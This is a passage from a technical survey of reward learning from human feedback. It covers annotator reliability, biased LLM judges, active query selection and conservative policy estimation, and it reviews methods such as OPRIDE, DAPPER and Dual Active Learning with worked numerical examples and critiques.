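Doubling every reliability parameter $\alpha_j$ and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model needs a fixed unit of reliability. The model also assumes that everyone has the same reward function. An annotator who consistently prefers brief answers when most people prefer detailed ones will therefore look unreliable even if they make no mistakes. Liu and colleagues ask whether a system should then learn an average preference, a preference for each group or one for each person, which more labels can't settle.

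Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate annotators' reliability from their backgrounds and include the resulting uncertainty in the reward estimate. They represent reliability with a rationality parameter, which is a weighted sum of traits such as age, education and familiarity with language models, with one trait's weight fixed to set the unit. The reward is linear in known features, with weights $\theta$.

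The likelihood contains the product of $\theta$ and the trait weights $\gamma$, so fitting both at once is not a convex problem. Fitting either one with the other held fixed is convex, and the algorithm alternates between small updates to each. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that it converges to the true weights up to an error proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of labels. The proof requires that the algorithm starts close enough to the true weights and that the two sets of weights interact only weakly.

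For uncertainty, they divide the Fisher information per label into blocks for $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The information about the reward that remains when reliability is unknown is

$$\tilde{\mathcal I}=\mathcal I_{\theta\theta}-\mathcal I_{\theta\gamma}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,\mathcal I_{\gamma\theta}.$$

The subtracted term is the cost of having to estimate reliability from the same labels, and leaving it out would make the intervals too narrow. The lower confidence bound for a response is then

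$$\hat r(x,y)-q\,\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,y)^\top\tilde{\mathcal I}^{-1}\phi(x,y)}{M}},$$

with $q=1.96$ for the lower end of a 95% interval. Cautious best-of-$n$ sampling ranks the responses by this bound instead of by the estimate.

With high probability, the response that it keeps falls short of the best candidate by at most

$$\frac{3q}{\sqrt M}\,\Big\|\tilde{\mathcal I}^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,y^*)\big]\Big\|$$

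on average over prompts, where $y^*$ is the best candidate. The confidence level determines $q$ in this bound. As in the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, the labels need to cover only the best responses well. The result assumes independent labels and a correct model, so it offers no protection against a bias that annotators share.

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from language models. The scores gave 42,306 comparisons. Estimated reliability was higher among people aged 55 to 64 than in the baseline age group, and higher among people somewhat familiar with language models. The researchers then sampled 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, chose the best of the first $n$ both with and without the lower bound, and scored the choices with a separate reward model.

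 The table shows the average scores for the simplest version.

| Candidates per prompt | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound raised the score by about 1% to 2%. Across this version and three others with an additional penalty, it did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the comparisons use the same prompts and reward model, and there are no standard errors. The lower bound did not stop overoptimization, since both scores fell by about 50 points between 40 and 128 candidates. Both columns use the same estimated reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether modelling the annotators helped.

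To compare answers from two language models, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two estimated rewards, on the grounds that the answers are independent. But both estimates use the same fitted weights, so their errors are correlated. The correct variance depends on the difference between the two answers' features, and for similar answers it can be far smaller than the sum. In their test of two models on 805 prompts, wins exceeded losses by only 6, and overly wide intervals may have caused real differences to be counted as ties.

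### A bias that annotators share

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is longer and annotators pick it 60% of the time. The estimated advantage of the longer answer converges to $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$, although the true advantage is zero.

| Labels | Estimated advantage | Standard error | Estimate minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
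| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

With 100 labels, the cautious estimate is just below zero before rounding, so the system does not favour the longer answer. With 10,000 labels, even the cautious estimate is above zero, and the system would have to subtract about 20 standard errors to avoid the mistake. Conservatism helps when labels are scarce, but it does not correct a bias that the labels share. If the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of other pairs, a shorter answer that is truly better by less than 0.41 will also lose to a longer one.

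Correcting for random mistakes makes this worse. If developers assume a 10% error rate, the correction turns the observed 60% into $(0.60-0.10)/0.80=62.5\%$ and raises the longer answer's estimated advantage to 0.51. Ensembles don't help either, since every model learns the same preference for length.

The remedy has to come from information that the bias does not affect. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study this for labels from language models, with a smaller set of trusted human labels alongside. They give the judge's log-odds an extra term,

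$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge prefers }y_1)}{P(\text{judge prefers }y_2)}=z^\top\theta+w^\top a,$$

where $z$ is the difference in features, $w$ describes the properties of the pair that may sway the judge, and $a$ is the unknown strength of the bias. Human labels depend only on $z^\top\theta$.

In the example with two answers, 10,000 judge labels show that quality and length together contribute 0.41, but not how much each contributes. A hundred trusted human labels would estimate the quality difference with a standard error of 0.20. Adding any number of judge labels would not improve that estimate, because they would only determine the strength of the bias. When two answers have equal length, $w$ is zero, and a judge label is as informative about quality as a human label.

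Du and colleagues therefore choose pairs by how much information about human preferences remains after estimating the bias, and give more weight to the aspects of the reward that affect the policy most. They tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with 17 judges and 15 budgets. The method reduced an estimate of the policy's loss by 29.1% on average, compared with a similar design that ignored the information lost to estimating the bias.

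The method depends on $w$ including the right properties. Du and colleagues learn these properties from earlier pairs with both human and judge labels, and show that errors in $w$ can turn the method's advantage into a disadvantage. If the trusted people also favour longer answers, we cannot detect that bias from their labels.

### How choosing the pairs changes the estimate

Active learning uses earlier answers to choose later questions, so the labelled pairs are no longer a random sample. Whether this matters depends on whether the preference model is correct. Let $q_i$ be the $i$-th query and $a_i$ its answer. The probability of the whole record is

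$$\prod_i P(q_i\mid\text{earlier queries and answers})\;P(a_i\mid q_i,\theta).$$

The first factor describes the selection rule. Given the answers already recorded, it does not depend on $\theta$, so it drops out when we maximize over $\theta$. If the preference model is correct, developers can fit the reward with the usual likelihood, or compute a Bayesian posterior, without correcting for selection.

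The estimate can still be wrong on average in small samples. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the system collects two comparisons between them. If the first answer loses both, the system drops it. Otherwise it collects two more. The first answer loses both of the opening comparisons a quarter of the time, and its recorded win rate then stays at 0. If it wins one of them, its final win rate averages 50%, and if it wins both, 75%. The overall average is

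$$\tfrac14\times0+\tfrac12\times50\%+\tfrac14\times75\%\approx44\%,$$

although each comparison was a fair coin flip. An unlucky start is never corrected because the system stops asking.

Confidence intervals that assume independent data also fail. Suppose the system checks a 95% interval after every 100 labels and stops once the interval excludes an even split. If the two answers are equally good and the limit is 1,000 labels, the system declares a winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. A lower confidence bound based on such an interval is less cautious than it appears.

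Zhao and Jun's algorithm avoids this problem by collecting fresh labels at the end. Liu, Lu and Sun assume independent data, so the guarantee for their intervals does not extend to actively chosen pairs. Das and colleagues' guarantee for APO covers queries that depend on earlier answers, but it bounds the order of the loss and does not give a practical interval for each reward. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that valid inference under such complications "remains largely open".

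If the preference model is wrong, the choice of pairs can change the fitted reward, even with unlimited labels. Random mistakes are enough to cause this. Suppose four answers, P, Q, M and Z, have true rewards of 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0. Annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons at random, and developers fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. One set of queries compares P with Z, Q with M, and M with Z. A second set adds an equal number of comparisons of P with Q.

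| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward without P against Q | Fitted reward with P against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| Q | 2.8 | 2.11 | 1.92 |
| M | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of queries, the system wrongly ranks Q above P. P's reward comes from one large gap, which the mistakes shrink a lot, while Q's comes from two smaller gaps, which the mistakes shrink less. More labels for the same three pairs would reduce the system's estimated uncertainty without correcting the order. A model that included the 10% error rate would recover the true rewards from either set.

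*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the general case. When preferences are close to even, the fitted reward is a weighted least-squares approximation to people's log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the paper's example with three equally sampled pairs, the fitted reward ranks another answer above the one people would judge best on reflection. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines whether a Bradley-Terry reward can represent a given distribution of comparisons at all.

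Selection can also expose biases that cancel in a random sample. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair, but a judge favours the more formal response by 10 percentage points on technical questions and disfavours it by 10 points on personal ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge prefers the formal response 50% of the time overall. If a selection score causes 80% of the labels to come from technical questions, the judge prefers it 56% of the time, and a reward model with a single weight for formality learns a reward advantage of 0.24 for the formal response. Du and colleagues derive this effect in general and conclude that checking a judge against people on random pairs does not guarantee that its labels are safe on selected pairs.

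### Questions that people cannot answer

The most informative pair for a model may be one that people cannot judge. If two responses are almost equally good, an annotator may be unable to decide, or may guess if forced to choose. We can allow for this by multiplying the value of a query by the chance that people can answer it. In the three-answer example, comparing A with B raises the determinant by 34.5% and comparing B with C raises it by 25%. If annotators can decide the first comparison less than 72% as often as the second, the second is the better query. This calculation treats an undecided answer as uninformative, although such an answer suggests that the two rewards are close.

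In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how often people cannot decide. Five participants watched pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and chose the one closer to a reference video in body height and tilt, or said they couldn't decide. A pair was harder to rank when both videos differed from the reference by similar amounts. Two videos can therefore look different and still be hard to rank, for example if one robot walks too high and the other too low by the same amount.

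Participants could not choose between the options in about 60% of the closest pairs, but they chose in every pair that differed by more than 0.4 on the paper's scale. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. They judged against a fixed reference, so the study is better evidence of what people can see than of how settled their own preferences are.

DAPPER learns from the undecided answers to predict which pairs people can judge. It uses this prediction to choose which earlier policy to compare with the current one. It also adds the prediction to the reward, so that people can tell the behavior of new policies apart from that of earlier ones. After each update of the reward model, it trains a new policy from scratch, because a policy that starts from the previous one tends to behave much like it.

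In the main experiments, simulated annotators labelled the pairs and gave no preference when a pair's difference was below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. DAPPER needed the fewest queries at all three thresholds, and Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that it needed about a tenth as many as earlier methods. At a threshold of 0.4, the methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to learn the task within 2,000 queries. DAPPER without the extra reward for distinguishable behaviour needed more than three times as many queries as the full method.

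DAPPER still beat the basic single-policy method when the threshold was zero and every pair was answerable, so some of its advantage comes from its more varied policies. Favouring easy pairs too strongly made learning less efficient, because the system kept choosing the same kinds of comparison.

In another test, GPT-5 supplied the labels. It could not decide on 24% of DAPPER's queries, compared with 47% of the basic method's. When it did choose, it was correct 85% of the time with DAPPER and 62% with the basic method. This is better evidence that choosing answerable pairs improves the labels themselves, though GPT-5's difficulties with video may not match people's.

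*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons for robot arms with a fixed rule instead of learning which ones people can judge. It first keeps the pairs of clips in which the arm moves most, then selects those whose directions of movement differ most, on the assumption that people will find them easier to compare. A separate part of the method rewards the robot for reaching states that it has rarely visited but that resemble those in the preference data.

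The formula for direction is flawed because it can score two clips of the same movement as opposites. It uses principal component analysis to find the main axis of movement in each clip, and favours pairs whose axes have the lowest cosine similarity. But an axis has no forward or backward direction, so the similarity between two clips of the same movement can be either 1 or −1, the lowest possible value.

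In six simulated tasks such as opening doors and windows, the best version of SENIOR succeeded 97% of the time on average after a million steps. The strongest alternative reached 70%, and Hu and colleagues' method, which selects queries to match the current policy, reached 53%. On one task, SENIOR came close to 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. The selection rule and the exploration reward each helped alone, but using both worked better than using either one. In 20 attempts on a real robot arm, SENIOR's policy opened a door 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the best alternative.

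A program supplied the training labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so these results do not show that people find SENIOR's pairs easier to judge. In two tasks, Ni and colleagues made 10% of the labels wrong. Performance dropped sharply, which suggests that avoiding wrong labels is valuable, but the errors did not depend on how hard a pair was to judge.

If annotators see only easy pairs, where the difference is clear, the system gets little direct evidence about fine differences and has to infer them from the preference model. In B-Pref, uncertainty-based selection produced more ties than random selection but still trained better robots, so a query can be worth asking even if people sometimes cannot answer it.

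## How query selection and conservative estimation affect each other

A system can use the standard error of an estimated reward both to choose which responses to show annotators and to choose which to show users. For annotators, it makes sense to favour responses with a high upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus the standard error. This principle is called optimism. For users, it makes sense to use a pessimistic policy, which favours responses with a high lower confidence bound, the estimate minus the standard error.

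| Answer | Estimate | Minus one standard error | Plus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| B | 1.10 | −0.06 | 2.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three-answer example, the next query should compare B with A, because B has the highest upper bound and is therefore worth testing. In the meantime, users should get A, which has the highest lower bound. These choices do not conflict, because a mistake has different consequences in each case. If B does badly in the query, we have used one label and learned something, whereas a bad answer in deployment harms every user who receives it and usually goes unlabeled.

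New labels then shrink the penalty on B. Suppose annotators compare A with B 20 times. B should win about 16 of these comparisons if its true reward is 2.25, and about 5 if it is −0.06. Refitting the rewards to all the labels gives the following results.

| B's wins against A | Estimate for B | Standard error of B | Lower bound for A | Lower bound for B | Answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
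| 16 of 20 | 2.18 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 1.63 | B |
| 5 of 20 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.82 | −0.32 | A |

Pessimism also makes some labels unnecessary. An answer that has won only 1 of 4 comparisons with C has an upper bound of 0.06, far below A's lower bound. Its standard error is as large as B's, but the uncertainty does no harm because a pessimistic policy will not use the answer anyway.

### Cautious collection and optimistic deployment

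Suppose the system also chooses queries conservatively, always comparing the two answers with the highest lower bounds, A and C. After another 100 comparisons with the same split, A's standard error falls to 0.16, but B's lower bound is still −0.06 because B has no new comparisons. If B's true reward is 2.25, users lose 1.26 in reward on every answer, and more labels won't change that because the system never tests B.

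Sampling queries from a cautious policy is almost as bad. If the policy used lower bounds as rewards, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, B would appear in about one pair in 1,900.

Optimistic deployment has the opposite problem. The system gives users B because its upper bound is 2.25, but that bound is based on only four labels. If B's true reward is −0.06, each answer is worth 1.05 less than A would have been. During data collection, B would lose comparisons and its estimate would soon be corrected, but in deployment the error can last until someone collects more labels on B.

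Some systems use uncertainty for only one of these purposes. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* selects queries by ensemble disagreement but trains its policy on a point estimate of the reward. The greedy-sampling result described earlier shows that, in theory, a strong KL penalty can make a lower bound unnecessary.

### OPRIDE

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines exploratory queries with a cautious policy for robots. Its algorithm starts with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without rewards. It can select only a few pairs of 50-step clips from the collection for comparison, ten in the main experiments.

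1. Fit several reward functions to the labels so far, each on a different resample.
2. For each reward function, train a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state if the robot acts well from then on.
3. Ask an annotator to compare the two clips whose relative value is most in dispute, and repeat from the start until the budget runs out.
4. Average the reward functions and use the result to label every step in the collection with a reward.
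5. Train a policy on the relabelled data with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, but discount the future more heavily where the value estimates vary.

The query score in the third step is a difference of value differences. For clips $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and value functions $V_i$ and $V_j$, it is

$$\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|=\Big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_i(\tau_2)\big)-\big(V_j(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\Big|.$$

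The score measures how far the two functions disagree about one clip's lead over the other. If one function values the clips at 8 and 5 and the other values them at 6 and 7, the first clip's leads are 3 and -1, so the score is 4. If the second function instead values them at 18 and 15, the score is zero, because both functions give the first clip a lead of 3.

Like Lindner and colleagues, Yang and colleagues want to avoid using labels on behaviour that a good policy would never choose, so they use values instead of rewards. A state's value is defined assuming good actions from there on, so it hardly depends on clearly inferior actions. But the score does not measure how good the clips are, so the algorithm can still choose two poor clips if the value functions disagree strongly about them.

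The caution comes in the last step. To estimate the value of an action, the offline algorithm adds its reward to the value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor $\hat\gamma$:

$$\hat r(s,a)+\hat\gamma\,V(s').$$

OPRIDE lowers the discount factor from the usual 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of actions in each training batch whose value estimates vary most. If the reward is 0.5 and the next state's value is 40, this reduces the action's estimated value from 40.1 to 28.5.

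Unlike a lower confidence bound, this penalty always applies to 30% of the batch, so it does not fade as labels accumulate. A smoother version, which bases the discount on the size of the variance, avoids this problem and scored about the same. Also unlike a lower confidence bound, the lower discount reduces the estimate only when future values are positive. If the next state's value were −40, it would raise the estimate from −39.1 to −27.5. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine whether values are positive, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes no preference. The paper's theory avoids this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

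### What each part of OPRIDE contributes

Yang and colleagues report that their method, OPRIDE, averages 65.3 with ten queries on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The next best method, the information-directed approach of Lindner and colleagues, averages 57.0. On this scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. OPRIDE's ten individual scores average 67.3, so the printed 65.3 seems to be an error. Across all 24 Meta-World tasks in the paper, the averages are 61.3 and 52.5. OPRIDE's lead is smaller on six maze tasks, where the scores are 56.8 and 52.8.

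The next table separates the parts on seven tasks. Its first row is Preference Transformer, an earlier method whose reward network OPRIDE reuses.

| Queries | Lower discount where values vary | Peg insertion | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | No | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| Random | Yes | 13.8 | 58.1 |
| Disagreement about rewards | Yes | 9.7 | 56.8 |
| Value differences (OPRIDE) | Yes | 79.0 | 83.5 |

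Selecting queries by disagreement about rewards did no better than selecting them at random, but selecting them by value differences did much better. Most of that gain came from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping. On the task of pressing a button behind a wall, random queries scored 77.2 and OPRIDE scored 77.7.

No experiment uses OPRIDE's queries without lowering the discount. The closest run lowered it only to 0.95 and averaged 71.0 on four tasks. On the same tasks, random queries with the full discount reduction averaged 70.2, Preference Transformer 53.4 and complete OPRIDE 84.7. Each part alone therefore added about 17 points over Preference Transformer, and both together added 31. The two parts seem to help almost independently, although these four tasks leave out the two on which the queries mattered most.

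The discount of 0.7 and the share of 30% were also the best settings tried on these four tasks. Changing the discount to 0.8 lowered the average to 76.8, and changing the share to 20% lowered it to 77.0. Yang and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of discount, which somewhat overstates the result. They also claim that lowering the discount works better than penalizing the reward. But the scores they give for penalized rewards are identical to those of another method with random queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

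Ten labels may contribute little on the push task. In a further test, the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 there with a reward of zero for every step, against 59.1 for OPRIDE. Offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they can learn something useful even from a meaningless reward. The four competing methods scored between 1.8 and 30.7 on this task, all below the zero-reward score. In a separate test of different label budgets, OPRIDE scored 50.9 on the push task with ten labels, 76.8 with 20 and 84.0 with 100. Ten labels clearly mattered on the sweep task, where OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero reward 29.0.

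Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons in each of five Atari games. OPRIDE had the highest score in all five, including 256.7 in Breakout against 153.7 for the next-best method. This is rare evidence from people answering selected queries. However, the paper describes the queries as chosen by OPRIDE, so it is unclear how the other methods got their labels.

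The paper's theorem covers an idealized algorithm, which keeps every reward function that fits the labels well enough and finds the best policy under each. It then picks the two of these policies whose difference in value varies most across the retained reward functions, runs both, and asks for a comparison of the resulting behaviour. With $N$ recorded trajectories and $K$ labels, the final policy's suboptimality is at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ plus one that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. Restricting the queries to recorded behaviour adds a third term to this bound, which also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ if the recordings cover the best policy.

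The idealized algorithm is pessimistic about how the environment responds to actions but not about the reward. It has no variable discount, and it outputs an average of all the policies it explored. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind the queries, but it doesn't justify the particular form of caution the experiments used.

### Dual Active Learning

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024; since revised) matches theory and method more closely. Its algorithm chooses both the conversation, meaning a prompt with two responses, and the annotator who will judge it. The Fisher information matrix used to make these choices also determines how cautious the policy should be.

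Each prompt belongs to a known category, such as law or music, and each annotator has a reliability $\alpha$ for each category. Reliability multiplies the log-odds, as in the previous section. Let $H$ be the information from the labels so far, $z$ the difference in features between the two responses, and $p=\sigma(\alpha\,\hat\theta^\top z)$ the predicted preference. By the determinant lemma, a new label multiplies the determinant by

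$$1+\alpha^2\,p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z.$$

The algorithm picks the conversation and annotator for which this is largest, collects the label, refits the weights and repeats. Asking an annotator with $\alpha=2$ to compare A with B would raise the determinant by 137%, compared with 34.5% for an annotator with $\alpha=1$.

As the previous section showed, a less reliable annotator can be more informative when the reward gap is large. Liu and colleagues conclude that legal questions should sometimes go to non-lawyers. The mathematics supports this only if non-lawyers' mistakes follow the assumed formula. The extra information comes entirely from how often they choose the worse answer, so if they err for a reason the formula doesn't account for, such as a preference for confident prose, their mistakes mislead the system.

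After spending a budget of $T$ labels, the algorithm computes a pessimistic policy as Zhu and colleagues do, but with the Fisher information per label in place of their unweighted matrix. Its confidence set remains valid for queries that depend on earlier answers, which an ordinary interval does not guarantee. Once $T$ is large enough, the policy's suboptimality is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

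$$2\sqrt{\frac{C_1}{T}\Big[d\log\Big(e+\frac{C_2T}{d}\Big)+\log\frac2\delta\Big]}\;\Big\|M_*^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big]\Big\|.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unspecified constants, and $M_*$ is the information per label under the best possible design. Apart from a logarithm, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

The last factor links query selection to conservative estimation. It is small if the chosen queries give precise information about the responses of the best policy $\pi^*$. D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $M$ rather than minimizing this factor directly. Suppose one design gives an information of 1 about each of two features, and another gives 4 about one feature and 0.5 about the other. The second design has twice the determinant. But if the best policy's responses differ only in the feature that the second design measures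 less precisely, the factor is 41% larger under that design than under the first. Liu and colleagues say that a higher determinant typically reduces suboptimality, and they check this by simulation.

### Evidence and assumptions in Dual Active Learning

The main simulation had five features, 20 annotators and 10,000 candidate conversations, from which each method selected 1,000. The determinant of the estimated weights' covariance matrix was about 34,000 times smaller with joint selection than with random selection. With five features, that means the variance in a typical direction was about eight times smaller. Choosing conversations actively but annotators at random gave a determinant about seven times larger than joint selection, or a variance about 50% larger per direction.

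Even so, the average error in the weights was 1.25 with joint selection, higher than the 1.12 from estimating every weight as zero. This is less damaging than it sounds, because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant does not change the best action in this simulation. The policy's shortfall was smaller than with any other method, and beyond about 700 labels it fell roughly like $1/\sqrt T$. However, the set-up favours pessimism because every candidate pair included the best possible response, so any selection of pairs would cover the best policy.

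For language models, Liu and colleagues used the PRISM comparisons, with people in 14 groups and questions in 22 categories. They trained a linear layer with 3,072 weights on 5,000 labels. The resulting reward model ranked 90.6% of the pairs correctly in an easy set of instructions, compared with 79.0% after random selection. On code in six programming languages, it was correct 56% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

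They also used each reward model to pick the best of the two to four responses to each PRISM question, and averaged the human scores of the picked responses.

| What the method selects | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Conversations only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Conversations only, ignoring label noise | 68.8 | 68.7 |
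| Conversations only, by APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection did best, beating random selection by a small but statistically significant 0.5 to 1 point. Selecting only conversations gave no clear benefit over random selection, and Das and colleagues' APO did clearly worse. These tests also used the response with the highest estimated reward, with no penalty for uncertainty. They therefore support the selection method but not its combination with a pessimistic policy, which the paper tests only in simulation.

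The theory assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features and that every annotator's reliability is known. In the language-model experiments, reliability was unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimated it beforehand together with the reward and treated the estimates as exact. This step needs its own labels. It also fixes the reliability of all 14 groups at 1 in one category, which sets the unit but assumes that every group is equally reliable there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward may miss complex preferences. For neural reward models, they suggest replacing $z$ with the gradient of the reward difference, but they do not prove that the guarantees still hold.

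### Comparisons that miss the relevant uncertainty

An optimistic algorithm can select the right responses to ask annotators about but pair them in an uninformative comparison. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found this problem in several optimistic algorithms for online learning. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so an optimistic algorithm must measure uncertainty relative to a baseline. Both responses it shows annotators may be uncertain relative to that baseline, while comparing them with each other does little to reduce this uncertainty.

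Suppose again that a fourth answer, D, has the same record as B. An optimistic system would favour both and might ask annotators to compare them. The standard error of the difference between A and B is 1.18. Comparing B with D, however many times, cannot reduce this error below 0.85, because those comparisons can't show whether B and D are both overrated. Four comparisons of A with B would reduce it to 0.76.

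Value-incentivized preference optimization, one of the algorithms Li and Yan examine, favours reward functions under which some policy would do much better than a fixed baseline. It draws both responses from its current policy. Their counterexample has three responses, with a true reward of 1 for the baseline response and 0 for the other two. If the first query happens to compare the two poor responses, the result doesn't contradict the idea that both are excellent. The optimistic policy then almost always produces one of these two, so annotators keep comparing them.

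Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 short of the best value of the KL-regularized objective for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the algorithm allows and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If $r_{\max}=1$, this is about 11,000 rounds for $\beta=0.1$ and more than $10^{21}$ for $\beta=0.02$, which is close to the value that worked best for InstructGPT.

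One obvious fix, drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, works badly if the reference policy mostly gives poor responses. The current policy's response then wins nearly every time, so the system can't distinguish excellent responses from good ones. The proven loss in this case is much smaller, at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64, so the result shows that the problem exists but not that it is serious.

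Li and Yan propose updating the baseline each round. The annotator compares a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy. The algorithm then refits the reward with a bonus measured relative to the current policy and uses the result to produce the next policy. If the current policy gives A, the bonus favours responses that might beat A, such as B, and the next comparison is A against B.

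They prove that the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows at most like $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, with a factor that is only polynomial in the range of rewards and the number of responses. Earlier bounds grew like $\sqrt T$ but had factors exponential in $r_{\max}/\beta$. The new bound on the average shortfall falls more slowly when the KL penalty $\beta$ is stronger. Halving that bound takes about 4.3 times as many rounds at $\beta=0.1$ and 8 times as many at $\beta=1$.

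The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of unrelated responses. A language model has so many possible responses that even a polynomial factor in their number makes the bound useless in practice without some way to share information between responses. The evidence is also theoretical, so it does not show how often real systems run into these traps.

The total shortfall also counts the reward lost while exploring, so it is the right measure if users receive the exploratory responses. If annotators alone see them, only the final policy matters, and developers can derive a cautious policy from the labels after collecting them.

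OPRIDE and Dual Active Learning avoid the fault that Li and Yan describe, because both score a query by the uncertainty about the difference between its two options. But the most uncertain difference may still be irrelevant to which policy is best.

### When the shared uncertainty estimate is wrong

Using the same uncertainty estimate to select queries and to estimate rewards conservatively means that one error can affect both. Suppose an overconfident ensemble gives B a standard error of 0.20 instead of 1.15. B's lower bound rises to 0.90, so B overtakes A and the system starts using it. Comparing A with B also appears less valuable, because the estimated increase in the determinant falls from 34.5% to 2.3%. Many other queries in a large pool would then rank higher, so the system would probably not collect more labels for B, even though its estimate rests on only four.

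Overestimating uncertainty does less lasting damage than underestimating it, because underestimation prevents the collection of labels that would reveal the mistake. If the ensemble overestimates the uncertainty about A, the policy may fall back to C and annotators may get unnecessary queries about A. But the labels from those queries lower the estimated uncertainty, provided that the uncertainty measure responds to them.

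The padded answer E from the discussion of ensembles is an extreme case. All five models scored it close to 2, although people would rate it at −1. Because the models agree, a cautious policy chooses E, and a search for disagreement would not select it for comparison. Ten comparisons of E with C would probably expose the error. E would have a 0.4% chance of winning five or fewer if the models were right, and a 97% chance given people's actual preferences. Those comparisons have to be selected for a reason other than ensemble disagreement, for example by sending annotators a random sample of the current policy's outputs.

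OPRIDE is exposed to this problem because its ensemble has only two members. The two reward functions share every layer except the last, so they also share any error in the features. Even if their errors were independent and normal, the two estimates would lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other 14% of the time by chance. Some clips with very uncertain values would therefore get neither a query nor a lower discount. A larger ensemble would have been practical, since Yang and colleagues report that going from two members to ten raised the training time on one task only from 1.1 to 1.3 hours. They give no scores for the larger ensembles.

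The information matrix in Dual Active Learning measures uncertainty only about qualities that its features represent. If the features omit a quality, the algorithm does not choose queries to learn about it, as with the last-layer method of Shen and colleagues. The penalty also does not account for uncertainty about that quality.

Errors in the reliability assigned to an annotator also affect both query selection and conservative estimation. Suppose the system uses $\alpha=2$ for an annotator whose true value is 0.5. On near-ties, it overestimates the information in this person's labels by a factor of 16, so it sends them more queries. It also underestimates the reward gaps from their answers. After 16 labels on a pair with a true reward gap of 1, the estimated gap would be about 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.26. The true gap would be almost three standard errors away, and more labels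 from the same person would shrink the standard error around the wrong value.

Liu and colleagues tested robustness to such errors by adding a random amount, up to 1, 2 or 3, to reliabilities whose true values lay between 0 and 2. The policy's performance remained stable. This suggests that somewhat misdirected queries are tolerable, which is plausible because a less informative label still helps. But every error was an overestimate, and they describe using the altered values only to select queries. The test therefore does not show what happens when the same errors also make the penalty too small.

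## Use with algorithms that train a separate reward model

When the reward model is separate, several steps lie between an annotator's label and the trained policy, and developers can intervene at each. Query selection determines which of the candidate comparisons annotators label. Developers can make training conservative in four ways. They can lower the reward, as ensemble penalties and PET do, or lower the estimated value of an action. They can also reduce the discount factor, as OPRIDE does, or constrain the policy to behaviour that the data cover. The training algorithm determines which of these four are available.

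| Algorithm | Pairs available for selection | Where conservatism can act | What the additions cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, such as PPO | New responses from the current policy | Reward, KL penalty | Extra responses to choose from, each scored by every reward model |
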